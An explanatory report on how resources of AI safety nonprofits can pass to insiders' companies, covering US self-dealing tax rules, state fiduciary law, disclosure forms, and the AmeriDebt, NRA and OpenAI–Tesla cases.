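# How resources of AI safety nonprofits reach affiliated companies, and which controls stop it

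## The ways resources leave a nonprofit, and the law that governs them

AI safety nonprofits study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, or pay others to study it. Most of the American ones are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. They pay little or no income tax, and their donors can deduct what they give. In return, they must devote their assets to a public purpose. Besides money, a research nonprofit may control a cluster of AI chips, test questions that no AI developer has seen, and the working hours of specialists whom companies would like to hire.

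The people who found, lead and fund these organisations often have interests in AI companies too. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now does most of its work through a for-profit company. Researchers at smaller groups have left to start firms, and some large donors to safety research own shares in AI developers. A related party is a person or company whose connection to the organisation could sway a deal, such as a director, a major donor or a firm that one of them owns. Self-dealing is a transaction between a charity and an insider or the insider's company.

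American law allows many transfers of resources from nonprofits to affiliated companies, on conditions. Federal tax law divides charities into public charities, which typically draw support from many sources, and private foundations, which usually have few donors and face stricter rules. State law adds duties for the directors of both. These rules apply only if something that belongs to the charity has moved, and in AI research this is often disputed.

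### When a departure is a transfer, and when it is not

A researcher who resigns from a nonprofit to join its founder's company takes no charitable property with her, because a charity does not own its staff. California, where much of the industry is based, also voids most contracts that would keep her from a competing job. But if an engineer on the charity's payroll spends half the week on the company's product, under a formal secondment or because he holds a post at both, the charity is supplying the company with labour that has monetary value. *Private foundations*, a guide from the US Internal Revenue Service, lists secretarial help, laboratories, libraries, publications and office space among the resources that count as self-dealing when a private foundation supplies them to an insider.

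People who leave a nonprofit also take knowledge with them. They may sell their general skills but not confidential information, especially if they ran the organisation. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Justice Walsh (1991) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that a fiduciary (a person legally required to act for another's benefit) is disloyal if he profits from information he received in confidence, even if the organisation loses nothing.

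Computing power is the easiest resource to value, because cloud companies post hourly prices for AI chips. The charity cannot use its chips while the founder's company is using them, so free or below-market use is a transfer to the company. A public charity loses nothing if the company pays the market rate, but a private foundation may not sell computing time to an insider even at that rate unless the public can buy it on the same terms. The IRS allows this exception only if the service is part of the foundation's charitable work and a substantial number of outsiders actually use it. In a 1979 ruling, the agency found self-dealing when a foundation that did research in agricultural economics rented spare offices to insiders with farming businesses, because a shared subject did not make the tenancy part of the research. A safety foundation that rented idle chips to its founder's AI company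 would be in much the same position.

A company that builds a product on a nonprofit's public paper or freely licensed code gets nothing its rivals could not also get. Even a private foundation may sell an insider a book at the price other readers pay. Raw data, private code, draft results and early access to any of these are different, because a buyer would pay for them. Federal valuation rules cover the right to use property as well as the property itself, so they cover a licence and arguably a three-month head start. Losses from copying are hard to see because the charity still has the original dataset after the company takes a copy. But the charity has given up the fee it might have charged, and perhaps the secrecy that made the data useful as a test.

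Money can leave a nonprofit through grants, loans, investments, purchases from an insider's company at a high price, or sales to it at a low one. Reputational benefits are harder to trace, because no invoice records what a company gains when a respected safety group praises its models. Treasury regulations allow a private foundation's insiders to receive incidental or tenuous benefits, such as the public credit a donor gets for the foundation's charitable work. A second IRS guide titled *Private foundations*, which covers this exception, concludes that its scope has strict limits. A formal licence to put the charity's name on a product would fall outside the exception, because a trademark is property.

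### Loyalty and private inurement

Directors and officers of a charity owe it a duty of loyalty. They must place its interests before their own and those of any other person or company, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Duty of Loyalty*, which also says that conflicts of interest are neither unusual nor generally prohibited. Besides contracts, the duty covers confidentiality and corporate opportunities, meaning business openings that belong first to the organisation, according to the same outlet's *Nonprofit Board Member Conflicts of Interest*. For example, a director who learns through the nonprofit that a government agency wants to buy an evaluation tool may not quietly take the order to his own firm. A donor who holds no post at the charity generally owes it no such duty, which is one reason tax law defines insiders more broadly.

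Private inurement, the tax-law counterpart, is the flow of a charity's income or assets to insiders. Section 501(c)(3) forbids it, and the penalty is the loss of the tax exemption. That penalty falls on the charity and the people it serves, while the insider may keep what he took. In 1996 Congress added a milder sanction, section 4958, which taxes the insider instead. The IRS's *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, a chapter of its examiners' manual, cites the House committee's expectation that the agency would revoke an exemption only when an organisation no longer operates as a charity.

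IRS examiners deciding whether to revoke a charity's exemption compare the size of the benefit with the size of the charity's regular work. They also consider whether violations were repeated, whether the charity had safeguards that might have prevented them, and whether the insider has restored what the charity lost. A charity has a much better case if it finds the problem and acts before the IRS does. Correction after the IRS discovers the problem is never enough on its own to save the exemption.

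### Two federal regimes

Section 4958 applies to public charities and some other exempt groups. It taxes excess benefit transactions, in which the organisation gives an insider, called a "disqualified person" in the code, more than it gets back. Voting board members, the chief executive and the finance chief automatically count as disqualified persons, and remain so for five years after leaving. Their close relatives, including siblings, also count, as does any company in which disqualified persons together hold more than 35% of the votes.

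For everyone else, the IRS weighs the facts. Founding the organisation, contributing substantially to it, or managing a large part of its activities or budget all count as evidence of influence. The head of a nonprofit's main research programme could therefore be a disqualified person without a seat on the board. If investors have diluted a founder's stake in a start-up to 30% of the votes, the stake falls below the 35% threshold and the company is not automatically a disqualified person. The founder may still be liable for a benefit that reaches him indirectly through the company.

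Another charity is never a disqualified person under these rules, even if the same people run both. But an excess benefit still counts if the organisation provides it through an intermediary, such as a friendly nonprofit, or through a company it controls. A harsher rule applies to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. If such a fund makes a grant, loan or similar payment to the donor or to the donor's 35% company, the whole payment counts as an excess benefit.

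Private foundations fall under a different rule, section 4941. It covers sales, leases, loans, services and almost any use of the foundation's assets for an insider's benefit, and a fair price is generally no defence. According to a 1985 IRS training text, such dealings may sometimes benefit a foundation, but Congress taxed them anyway to avoid the trouble of enforcing an arm's-length standard case by case. The exceptions mostly favour the foundation. An insider may lend it money without interest or give it free services for charitable use, and the foundation may pay insiders reasonable sums for personal services that its charitable work requires. Section 4946 separately lists the disqualified persons, who include managers, substantial contributors, their families (but not siblings) and their 35% companies.

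An example shows how much the two regimes differ. Suppose a nonprofit builds a dataset for testing whether AI models have dangerous abilities. An independent buyer would pay $2 million for it, but the nonprofit sells it for $500,000 to a company controlled by the nonprofit's founder, who sits on the nonprofit's board.

If the nonprofit is a public charity, the excess benefit is $2 million minus $500,000, or $1.5 million. The first tax is 25% of that, according to Counsel Stack's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions*, whose text of the code is current through Public Law 119-99. If the company does not correct the deal before the IRS mails a notice of deficiency or assesses the first tax, a further tax of 200% of the excess applies.

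If the nonprofit is a private foundation, the taxes apply to a larger amount. Govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code* defines the "amount involved" as the value of what either side gave, whichever is greater, which here is the full $2 million. The first tax is 10% of that amount for each year or part of a year until correction or IRS action ends the period. In 2006, Congress doubled the rate from 5%. The 200% tax is based on the property's highest value during the period, so a dataset that rose to $3 million would result in a $6 million tax.

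| | Public charity (section 4958) | Private foundation (section 4941) |
|---|---|---|
| Base of the tax | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| First tax on the buyer | 25%, once: $375,000 | 10%: $200,000 a year |
| Further tax if uncorrected | 200%: $3 million | 200%: at least $4 million |
| First tax on managers who knowingly took part | 10%, with a cap of $20,000 per deal | 5% a year, with a cap of $20,000 per deal |
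| Tax if the company had paid $2 million | None | $200,000 a year, and 200% if uncorrected |

All these taxes go to the Treasury. The charity recovers its loss only through correction, which under section 4958 means the company must repay the $1.5 million with interest, in cash and not by promissory note. With the charity's consent, the company may return the dataset instead, but it gets credit only for the dataset's value on the day of the sale or the day of return, whichever is lower. Test data may be worth very little once developers have seen the questions, and the company must then pay the difference in cash.

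The low caps on managers also matter. Ten per cent of $1.5 million is $150,000, but the directors who knowingly approved the sale owe at most $20,000 between them.

The section 4958 result also depends on the data's fair market value, which could be disputed because few people trade in unreleased evaluation data. Fair market value is the price on which a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree, with neither under compulsion and both reasonably informed. If the company's appraiser persuaded the IRS that the data was worth $600,000, the excess would shrink to $100,000 and the first tax to $25,000. Under section 4941, the same appraisal would reduce the tax to $60,000 a year.

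### The presumption of fairness

A public charity can take three steps before a deal to create a presumption that the price is fair. These steps shift the burden of proof to the IRS, according to Nonprofit Law Blog.

1. A board or committee with no conflicted members approves the terms before the deal takes effect.
2. It first obtains and relies on comparable prices, such as a current independent appraisal or offers from open bidding.
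3. It keeps a written record of the terms, the people present, the votes and the price data, and completes that record by its next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later.

Under the IRS manual, a director has a conflict of interest if he has a personal stake in the deal, if the insider can direct his employment or approve his pay, or if the two approve each other's transactions. An interested person must recuse himself, which means withdrawing from the decision. The founder in the example could answer the board's questions about the dataset but would have to leave before the debate and the vote. To defeat the presumption, the IRS must produce evidence strong enough to overcome the board's price data.

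Following the steps also protects the managers, since the IRS will not treat their participation in the deal as knowing. Skipping the steps does not show that the deal was improper. At least for AI research, the presumption is weakest at its second step. Boards can easily find market rates for salaries and chip time, but comparable sales of private test data or early access to results may hardly exist.

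### Fairness tests in Delaware and California

State law governs the directors' conduct, whether or not any federal tax is due. Delaware's leading case is *Oberly v. Kirby*. The F.M. Kirby Foundation held about 15% of Alleghany Corporation, a family company, and that stock made up 80% of the foundation's assets. A tax rule on business holdings required the foundation to sell most of it by 1986. In 1985 the foundation swapped 1,118,826 Alleghany shares for 2,062,940 shares of American Express that Alleghany owned, at market prices. All four foundation directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock, and Fred Kirby was both president of the foundation's board and chairman of Alleghany.

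Delaware's attorney general challenged the swap and asked the court to apply trust law, which almost entirely prohibits a trustee from dealing with himself. Walsh refused because the founder had chosen to create a corporation, and corporate law permits an interested deal if disinterested directors approve it or if it is fair. Three of the directors argued that there was no conflict, partly because the two who sat on both boards had stayed away from Alleghany's vote. The court disagreed because all four directors had voted on the swap for the foundation. Since no independent director was available to approve the swap, the interested directors had to prove its entire fairness, meaning that both their dealing and the price were fair.

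They won because the foundation's lawyer had bargained for more than a month with an investment bank that wanted a discount, and had obtained the market price. Any other way of selling so large a block would have brought less. The attorney general objected that Alleghany saved $26 million in tax and shared none of it with the foundation. Walsh answered that the test was what the stock was worth in the foundation's hands, not in Alleghany's. That reasoning favours corporate buyers. A dataset might spare the founder's company $20 million of work, but if no other buyer would pay more than $2 million, a court could well allow a sale at $2 million.

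Walsh held that section 144, Delaware's statute on conflicted deals, does not apply directly to charities, but he borrowed similar standards from it. In March 2025 Delaware rewrote section 144 to give conflicted directors and controlling stockholders new safe harbours, according to Plural Policy's *SB 21* (2025). The changes also apply to most past transactions, but not to lawsuits already pending on 17 February 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). It is unsettled whether courts will extend the new safe harbours to charities.

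California's test is in section 5233 of the Corporations Code, reproduced in FindHOALaw's *Corporations Code Section 5233*. It applies when a director has a material financial interest in a deal with the charity. The deal stands if the attorney general or a court approves it, before or after the fact. Otherwise, the charity must have entered it for its own benefit and on fair and reasonable terms, and a majority of the directors in office must have approved it in advance, knowing the facts and without counting the interested director's vote. In that case, the statute also sets a condition that is stricter than Delaware's rule. Either the board must have reasonably investigated and concluded in good faith that the charity could not get a better arrangement with reasonable effort, or no better arrangement was in fact available. A board that never looked for another buyer for its dataset can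 meet this condition only if no better arrangement was available.

The remedies fit AI resources fairly well. A court can order the director to hand over his profits from the deal, pay for the use of the charity's property, or return property the charity lost, along with any rise in its value. It can also add punitive damages for fraud or malice. A director who sold the dataset to his own company might therefore owe far more than the $1.5 million shortfall. But section 5233 covers only directors' interests, so it doesn't apply to a founder who left the board before the sale or a donor who never joined it, even though both might be disqualified persons under federal law.

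California's attorney general says the state's self-dealing rules bind out-of-state nonprofits that do business there, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*. A nonprofit with a Delaware charter and a San Francisco office may therefore have to satisfy both states' rules.

### Who may sue

Unlike a business, a charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors cheat it. Its beneficiaries are the public at large, so state law gives the attorney general the task of representing them. In *Oberly*, the attorney general complained that this made beneficiaries depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Walsh replied that Delaware law plainly assigned him the job, and added that an attorney general who declines to challenge a deal in effect ratifies it.

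Donors usually cannot sue because an outright gift ends their claim to the money. Members of the public usually cannot sue either, because they have no stake that differs from anyone else's and the tax code does not let them enforce sections 4941 and 4958. For a breach of charitable trust, California allows suits by the charity itself, its officers and directors, the attorney general, anyone the attorney general permits to sue (a "relator"), and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. That last category may allow a donor who attached enforceable conditions to a gift to sue. Section 5233 has a similar list for self-dealing but omits the last category.

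Insiders, then, are the main alternative to the state, but their colleagues can vote them out. The California Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, C.J., 2023). Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, sued her four fellow directors in May 2017 over a settlement with the founder's son, alleging self-dealing among other breaches. That November the four re-elected one another and left her off the board, which she called retaliation. They argued that a former director could not continue the suit, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a plaintiff need only be a director when she files. It reasoned that any other rule would let accused directors end a case by removing the person who brought it, and repeated its 1964 view that the attorney general alone cannot meet the need for enforcement. The court made no finding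 on Turner's allegations.

Time limits on lawsuits also protect insiders. In California, most plaintiffs must sue over self-dealing within three years of the transaction, or within two years of the attorney general receiving written notice of it. If no one filed a notice, the attorney general has ten years to sue.

### What the public can see

Outsiders learn of related-party deals mainly from Form 990, the annual return that most sizeable charities file with the IRS. A public charity must give copies of its last three returns to anyone who asks, according to California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. Private foundations file Form 990-PF instead.

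The two most important attachments are Schedule L and Schedule R. Schedule L covers transactions with insiders: excess benefit transactions that the charity acknowledges, loans, grants, and business dealings above certain thresholds, including those with companies in which insiders hold more than 35%. Schedule R covers a narrower set of related organisations, chiefly parents, subsidiaries and entities under common control. The charity must report whether it shared paid employees, facilities, equipment or other assets with them, so Schedule R is the place to look for secondments and shared computing. A company owned only by the founder would normally appear on Schedule L rather than Schedule R, so the questions about shared staff and equipment would not cover it.

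In the dataset example, Schedule L would show a $500,000 transaction with the founder's company and a short description. It would not show that the data was worth $2 million unless the charity reported an excess benefit. Resignations appear on neither schedule, and a free look at unpublished results would probably not appear on either. The information also arrives late. A charity on a calendar year that made the sale in January 2026 would owe its return in May 2027, and with the usual six-month extension could file it in November 2027, 22 months after the sale.

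## AmeriDebt and the National Rifle Association: two enforcement cases

Charities report their own insider deals in their annual returns, so the returns are only as reliable as the people who fill them in. In two cases outside AI, American authorities used other means to pursue insiders. Regulators alleged that fees paid to AmeriDebt, a credit counsellor in Maryland, went to a company its founder owned. New York's attorney general accused leaders of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights group in the United States, of spending the group's money on themselves, their relatives and favoured directors.

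### How money moved from AmeriDebt to DebtWorks

Credit counsellors advise people who cannot pay their debts. Many also run debt management plans. The client makes one monthly payment, and the counsellor divides it among the creditors, who may lower the client's interest rates in return. AmeriDebt, founded in 1996, advertised itself as a nonprofit that charged nothing up front. Its founder, Andris Pukke, owned DebtWorks, a for-profit company that processed AmeriDebt's plans.

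In November 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, sued AmeriDebt, DebtWorks and Pukke. Customers had been complaining, and Illinois had sued AmeriDebt earlier that year. The FTC alleged that AmeriDebt enrolled every customer in a plan without real counselling, kept each customer's first payment as a fee instead of passing it to creditors, and funnelled its profits to DebtWorks, Pukke and other affiliates. The FTC put the hidden fees at $170 million or more.

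A nonprofit credit counsellor may hire an outside firm to process payments. If the nonprofit's founder owns that firm, each price increase moves part of the nonprofit's surplus to him, though no single invoice looks like a gift. AmeriDebt's nonprofit status also helped it attract customers, and the FTC listed its claim to be a nonprofit among its deceptions.

The FTC has authority over companies that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, but not over genuine charities. AmeriDebt argued that its tax exemption put it outside the FTC's authority. In 2004 Judge Peter Messitte let the case go ahead because the FTC had alleged that AmeriDebt was a nonprofit in name only. The FTC probably could not use this argument against a research charity with a real programme and one bad contract.

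### The settlement and what customers got back

AmeriDebt filed for bankruptcy in June 2004, and the bankruptcy court replaced its managers with a trustee. In March 2005, AmeriDebt agreed to close its debt-plan business and transfer its clients to a third party. The court hearing the FTC's lawsuit did not freeze the assets of Pukke and DebtWorks and appoint a receiver to find them until April 2005, 17 months after the FTC sued.

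The FTC also pursued money that had reached Pukke's estranged wife, Pamela Pukke. It named her as a "relief defendant", meaning someone who holds disputed assets but is not accused of the wrongdoing. The FTC alleged that she had received as much as $4 million but accepted that she did not control the scheme. She gave up her claims to the frozen assets and her share of two homes.

Pukke settled on 9 January 2006, a day before the trial was due to start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AmeriDebt to Settle Lawsuits*. The settlement included a suspended judgment of $172 million, which Pukke and DebtWorks would owe in full only if they broke the terms. Pukke had to surrender nearly everything he owned, up to $35 million, for his former customers. He accepted a permanent ban from credit counselling but did not admit breaking the law.

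The $35 million was a maximum. *AmeriDebt founder settles $172M lawsuit* (Ambrose, 2006) warned that Pukke's creditors, including the IRS, might object to the deal, and that customers might receive nothing. In 2008 the FTC sent about $12.7 million to some 287,000 people, an average of $44 each, compared with alleged fees of about $600 each. Class actions against the defendants and related agencies added more than $7 million. The FTC's case timeline, *Federal Trade Commission v. AmeriDebt, Inc*, lists another $2.1 million in March 2011. Together these total about $22 million, or 13% of the judgment.

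### The IRS review and section 501(q)

The IRS can act against a charity without showing that it is a sham, and it was already auditing credit counsellors across the country. In May 2006 it reported on audits of 63 agencies that earned more than half of the industry's revenue. It had finished 41 of the audits and, in every case, had revoked the agency's tax exemption, proposed to revoke it or ended it in some other way. Examiners concluded that the agencies mostly sold debt plans and taught their clients little, and that many served the private interests of insiders or affiliated companies.

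Congress then added section 501(q) to the tax code in August 2006, setting extra conditions for credit counsellors that want a tax exemption. People who represent the broad interests of the public must control the board. Employees and others who profit from the agency's work may hold no more than 20% of the votes, although creditors' representatives, who gain when debtors repay, can raise that total to 49%. The agency must charge reasonable fees, waive them for people who cannot pay, and help people who do not want a debt plan or do not qualify for one. It may not pay or accept referral fees for such plans. If it is a charity under section 501(c)(3), it may draw no more than half of its revenue from creditors' payments for the plans, a limit that Congress phased in for existing agencies.

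Section 501(q) also forbids a credit counselling agency to own more than 35% of a company that lends money, repairs credit or processes debt plans. This limit would not have applied to DebtWorks, because Pukke, rather than AmeriDebt, owned the company. The cap on board votes is more relevant, since it prevents the founder and his associates from controlling the board that approves the contract. But a founder who stays off the board can still sell services to the agency, and the general rules on excess benefits are the only federal tax limit on his price. No similar statute covers research nonprofits.

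### Pukke and Sanctuary Belize

The settlement did little to deter Pukke. He later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for hiding assets in the AmeriDebt case. In 2018 the FTC sued him again over Sanctuary Belize, a resort development whose lots he and his partners sold to Americans, largely by telephone. After a trial in 2020, Messitte found that the sellers had deceived buyers, for example by promising that all the proceeds would go into the development. He ordered repayment of $120.2 million and held Pukke in contempt of the 2006 order, which had forbidden him to break the federal rule on telemarketing.

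Pukke appealed. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not let the agency win money from defendants. In 2022, the federal appeals court therefore ruled that section 13(b) could not support the $120.2 million award, but it upheld the full amount as a remedy for contempt, because Pukke had violated his earlier settlement.

The AmeriDebt complaint also relied on section 13(b), according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2006). The FTC could not now use that section to ask a court for $172 million, and would need another statute or a breach of its telemarketing rule. One repeat offender is weak evidence on whether the case deterred other founders, but Pukke's move to another industry does suggest that a ban covering a single industry has limits.

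### What the NRA paid its insiders

New York chartered the NRA in 1871, so the state's attorney general supervises it even though its headquarters are in Virginia. Attorney General Letitia James began investigating in April 2019. Shortly before that, The Trace, a news outlet that covers guns, and *The New Yorker* had reported that financial arrangements had drawn millions of dollars from the group to benefit top executives (The Trace, 2024). James sued in August 2020.

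Much of the detail about particular deals comes from the New York Attorney General's *Amended and Supplemental Verified Complaint* (2021). These details are allegations, and the jury did not rule on each one separately. Wayne LaPierre had run the NRA for nearly three decades as executive vice president. James alleged that he flew only by private charter for more than ten years, costing the NRA over $10 million, and that at least eight trips to the Bahamas with his family cost more than $500,000. LaPierre answered that the NRA's head of security required private flights. James replied that the NRA did not commission an independent security study until mid-2019 at the earliest.

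In 2018 LaPierre and his wife looked at a house near Dallas worth about $6.5 million. LaPierre said that he needed a refuge after threats that followed the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and that Ackerman McQueen, the NRA's advertising agency, had proposed buying the house. Wilson Phillips, the NRA's treasurer, signed an agreement under which the NRA would provide the $6.5 million. His office then told finance staff to send a first cheque of $70,000 without the required tax form, and they did. The deal collapsed and the NRA got its money back. LaPierre said he withdrew when he realised that Ackerman wanted the NRA to pay. Ackerman's finance chief testified that the agency pulled out after LaPierre's wife asked for a golf-club membership, which would have revealed the couple's address.

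Between 2014 and 2017 the NRA also paid about $1.4 million to HomeTelos, an information technology company whose chief executive had a longstanding personal relationship with Phillips. James alleged that Phillips did not disclose the relationship before the contract and answered "no" to the question about conflicts on his disclosure forms for 2016, 2017 and 2018.

In May 2018, shortly before he retired, Phillips also signed a contract to advise the NRA for $30,000 a month over five years, or $1.8 million in all. His successor testified that Phillips had never consulted for him. The audit committee's vice chair defended the hire by saying that Phillips had a lot of institutional knowledge, but knew of no work done under the contract. The committee's chair testified that an hourly arrangement had replaced the monthly fee, but according to James, Phillips kept sending monthly invoices under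 the original contract.

Other payments went to directors and relatives. Over 19 years the NRA paid about $3.7 million to a Florida gun group run by one of its own directors, who also received a consulting fee that rose from $168,000 to $220,000 a year. In 2018 Joshua Powell, LaPierre's chief of staff, signed a $25,000-a-month contract with McKenna, a firm that employed his wife as a contractor, and he disclosed her role late.

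James also alleged that executives had charged travel and entertainment to Ackerman, which then billed the NRA for "out of pocket expenses". An executive's private trip could therefore appear in the NRA's accounts as a payment to a supplier. A similar arrangement at a research nonprofit might hide a benefit to an insider in a cloud-computing bill.

### Why the audit committee did not stop the payments

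The NRA had a reasonable policy on paper, which required the audit committee to review every deal involving a conflict of interest, consider alternatives and record its reasons. The policy was broader than New York's statute on related-party transactions, which covers financial interests. The broader rule matters in cases like HomeTelos, because an officer's personal relationship may not give the officer a financial stake in the contract.

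James alleged that the committee rarely did this work. In 2016 it knew of at least eight related-party deals, worth about $668,000, and kept no record of checking market prices. The NRA had no internal auditor. The vice chair testified that he had suggested one at least twice, and that Phillips and the head of finance had told him they saw no cost benefit.

From late 2017, senior staff in the treasurer's office compiled their own list of suspect transactions and took it to an emergency meeting of the committee on 30 July 2018. The chair knew they would raise serious concerns and left before they spoke. According to James, the committee's report of the meeting did not mention whistleblowers, and nobody showed the list to the outside auditors. The partner in charge of the audit later said his team would probably have tested more transactions if it had seen the list.

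In September 2018 the committee approved seven conflicted deals after the fact, including HomeTelos, and acknowledged that several should have come to it in advance. James alleged that the members looked at no contracts or other documents before finding each deal fair. The chair blamed officers for leaving the deals off their forms and the NRA's general counsel, John Frazer, for not presenting them.

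### The failed bankruptcy and the refused dissolution

James asked the court to dissolve the NRA, recover money from four executives and bar them from running New York charities. According to WNYC, she alleged that their conduct contributed to losses of more than $64 million in three years. The NRA called the suit "baseless" and politically motivated (JURIST, *New York Attorney General files suit to shut down NRA for fraud*, 2020).

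In January 2021 the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas, which could have taken it out of James's reach. A federal judge dismissed the case that May because the NRA had not filed in good faith. He called it "nothing less than shocking" that LaPierre had excluded most of the board, the finance chief and the general counsel from the decision (quoted in NASCO's *Attorney General James Wins Dismissal of NRA’s Fraudulent Bankruptcy*, a statement by James's office).

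In March 2022, Justice Joel Cohen of the state's trial court threw out James's request to dissolve the NRA, the most severe remedy she sought. According to Courthouse News Service, he held that she had not alleged the kind of public harm that would justify the "corporate death penalty". He added that dissolution could burden the speech and assembly rights of the NRA's millions of members and should be a last resort. James kept 15 of her 18 claims, according to NRA Watch's *New York Attorney General Investigation*. The speech argument would carry less weight for a research charity with no members, but the requirement of public harm would still apply.

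### What the jury found

LaPierre announced his retirement just before the trial began in January 2024. Powell had settled for $100,000, according to Norwood News. On 23 February the jury found that LaPierre and Phillips had violated their duties to the NRA and cost it money.

In the New York Supreme Court's *Verdict Sheet* (2024), the jury put the harm from LaPierre's conduct at $5.4 million, of which he had already repaid $1,048,769.98, and the harm from Phillips's conduct at $2 million. The jury also found that the NRA had mishandled charitable funds and broken the state's whistleblower law, the ABA Journal reported. It found that Frazer had breached his duty and made false statements in the NRA's state filings, but that he had caused no financial harm and there was no cause to remove him. Those filings included the NRA's Form 990, so the public return had also failed as a control.

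The jurors awarded all the money for breaches of the general duty to act carefully and in good faith, and none under New York's statute on related-party transactions, which was written for insider contracts. They could have ordered Phillips to pay because of his consulting contract, but set the amount at zero. For ten other arrangements, including the payments to directors and to Powell's wife's firm, they decided whether the deal was a related-party transaction, whether James had proved that the board or an authorised committee had not properly approved it in advance, and whether the NRA had proved that it was properly ratified later.

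The answer to the last question favored the NRA. *NRA Responds to New York Trial Verdict* (2024), from the NRA's law firm, Brewer, counts eight of ten deals as properly ratified. Another version of the statement, Shooting Sports USA's *NRA Responds To New York Trial Verdict*, puts the count at 14 of 16. On either count, late approval validated most of the deals, despite James's allegation that the committee had barely looked at them. The federal presumption of fairness, by contrast, requires approval in advance.

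The NRA said the verdict confirmed its claim that former insiders and vendors had victimised it. The jury's awards partly fit that claim, since the repayments go to the NRA. The jury's findings on whistleblowers and false filings fit less well, because they concern the NRA's own conduct.

### Bans, a refused monitor and the appeal

Cohen decided the remaining remedies himself. In July 2024 he barred LaPierre from serving as an officer or director of the NRA for ten years because he wanted a "clear break from past practices", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Judge lets NRA keep its independence but pushes for reforms*. He placed no restrictions on Frazer, who he thought had mostly performed his duties in good faith. He also refused James's request for an outside monitor, partly because of the risk to the NRA's speech, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *NRA Legal Judgment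 Bans LaPierre From Working There for a Decade* (2024).

In the final judgment, on 11 December 2024, Cohen ordered 13 governance reforms and rejected seven others, according to Insurance Journal (2024). No one who sat on the audit committee between 2014 and 2022 may rejoin it. The NRA must tell its members each year what its leaders spent on first-class travel, and its nominating committee must look for newcomers to the 76-seat board. Rocky Marshall, a director who favoured reform, told The Trace that the order was "very minimal". The NRA said it had proposed many of the measures itself.

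The bans differ in scope. Phillips agreed not to hold a fiduciary post at any New York nonprofit for ten years. LaPierre, who did not settle, may not run the NRA or any entity under its direct control, but he may lead another charity. James had asked for a ban on LaPierre as wide as the one Phillips accepted.

LaPierre appealed without disputing the evidence or the jury's findings. In *People v National Rifle Assn. of Am., Inc* (2026), five judges of the New York Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously ruled against him on 2 June. He had argued that a statute requiring officers to "account for" their conduct obliged him only to explain it. The judges held that the phrase also covers a reckoning of funds, so he must repay more than $4.3 million with interest. He had also argued that a ban would prevent nothing because he had already resigned. The judges noted that he had hinted at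 returning if his health improved, and that the jury's verdict would have led to his removal anyway.

The judges upheld a requirement that LaPierre and the NRA get the court's approval for any settlement of what he owes under the judgment, because he had controlled the organisation for decades. Without that requirement, a friendly board could forgive the debt. The same risk arises whenever an insider owes money to a charity whose directors he chose.

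### The two ledgers

| | AmeriDebt | NRA |
|---|---|---|
| First payment to judgment | At most ten years (founded 1996, judgment January 2006) | Nearly eleven years from the start of the period the jury considered (March 2014 to December 2024); some payments were older |
| Start of the case to judgment | 26 months from the FTC's suit | 68 months from the start of the investigation |
| Money lost | $172 million in fees, alleged | $7.4 million, found by the jury |
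| Money recovered | About $22 million, including class actions | About $1.05 million repaid before the verdict; a further $6.35 million ordered, plus interest |
| Who receives it | Former customers | The NRA |
| Trigger | Customers' complaints and a state lawsuit | Press reports, after staff had complained internally |
| Control that failed | Separation of the nonprofit from its founder's company, as alleged; the settlement came before any trial | Advance review by the audit committee, and protection of whistleblowers |

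The losses are not directly comparable because the AmeriDebt figure covers everything that customers allegedly paid in hidden fees, whether or not the money reached Pukke, while the NRA figure covers only the harm that jurors attributed to two men. James said the defendants had contributed to a loss of more than $64 million, about nine times the jurors' figure.

The NRA also spent heavily to resist the case. James said the bankruptcy alone cost tens of millions of dollars in legal fees and other expenses, at least three times what the jury's findings require LaPierre and Phillips to repay. The finance staff had brought their list to the audit committee nine months before her investigation began.

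## OpenAI researchers at Tesla, 2017

The NRA's finance staff could list suspect transactions because each one involved a recorded payment. A charity that lends its employees to an insider's company may have no such record. The clearest known example in AI dates from early 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. Four of its people spent months working on Tesla's self-driving software. Elon Musk ran Tesla and was also an OpenAI director and its largest donor.

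The details came out through Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's later turn to profit. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that he lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. In January 2026, OpenAI gave its version in a blog post, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), and its president, Greg Brockman, testified about the work at the trial. Both had an interest in making Musk look bad. But in press reports of his own testimony, Musk disputes how one of the four came to join Tesla and does not deny that the four worked there.

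### Who went, and who paid them

By OpenAI's account, Musk asked for a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, went to Tesla with Ilya Sutskever, the research director, and two researchers, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI says they spent "significant time" on the work, which Brockman put at several months. "It was pretty clear this was not something we could say no to," he told the court, according to The Verge's live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

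OpenAI depended heavily on Musk's money. In Brockman's November 2017 notes, which OpenAI has published, Musk says he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash donations. He gave $5 million a quarter until he stopped that year, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*.

OpenAI almost certainly bore the cost of the Tesla work. CNBC's report of Brockman's testimony, quoted in Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*, describes "months of free work". OpenAI paid Brockman, Sutskever and Karpathy in 2017, according to its tax return, and neither its blog post nor the reports of the testimony mention any payment from Tesla.

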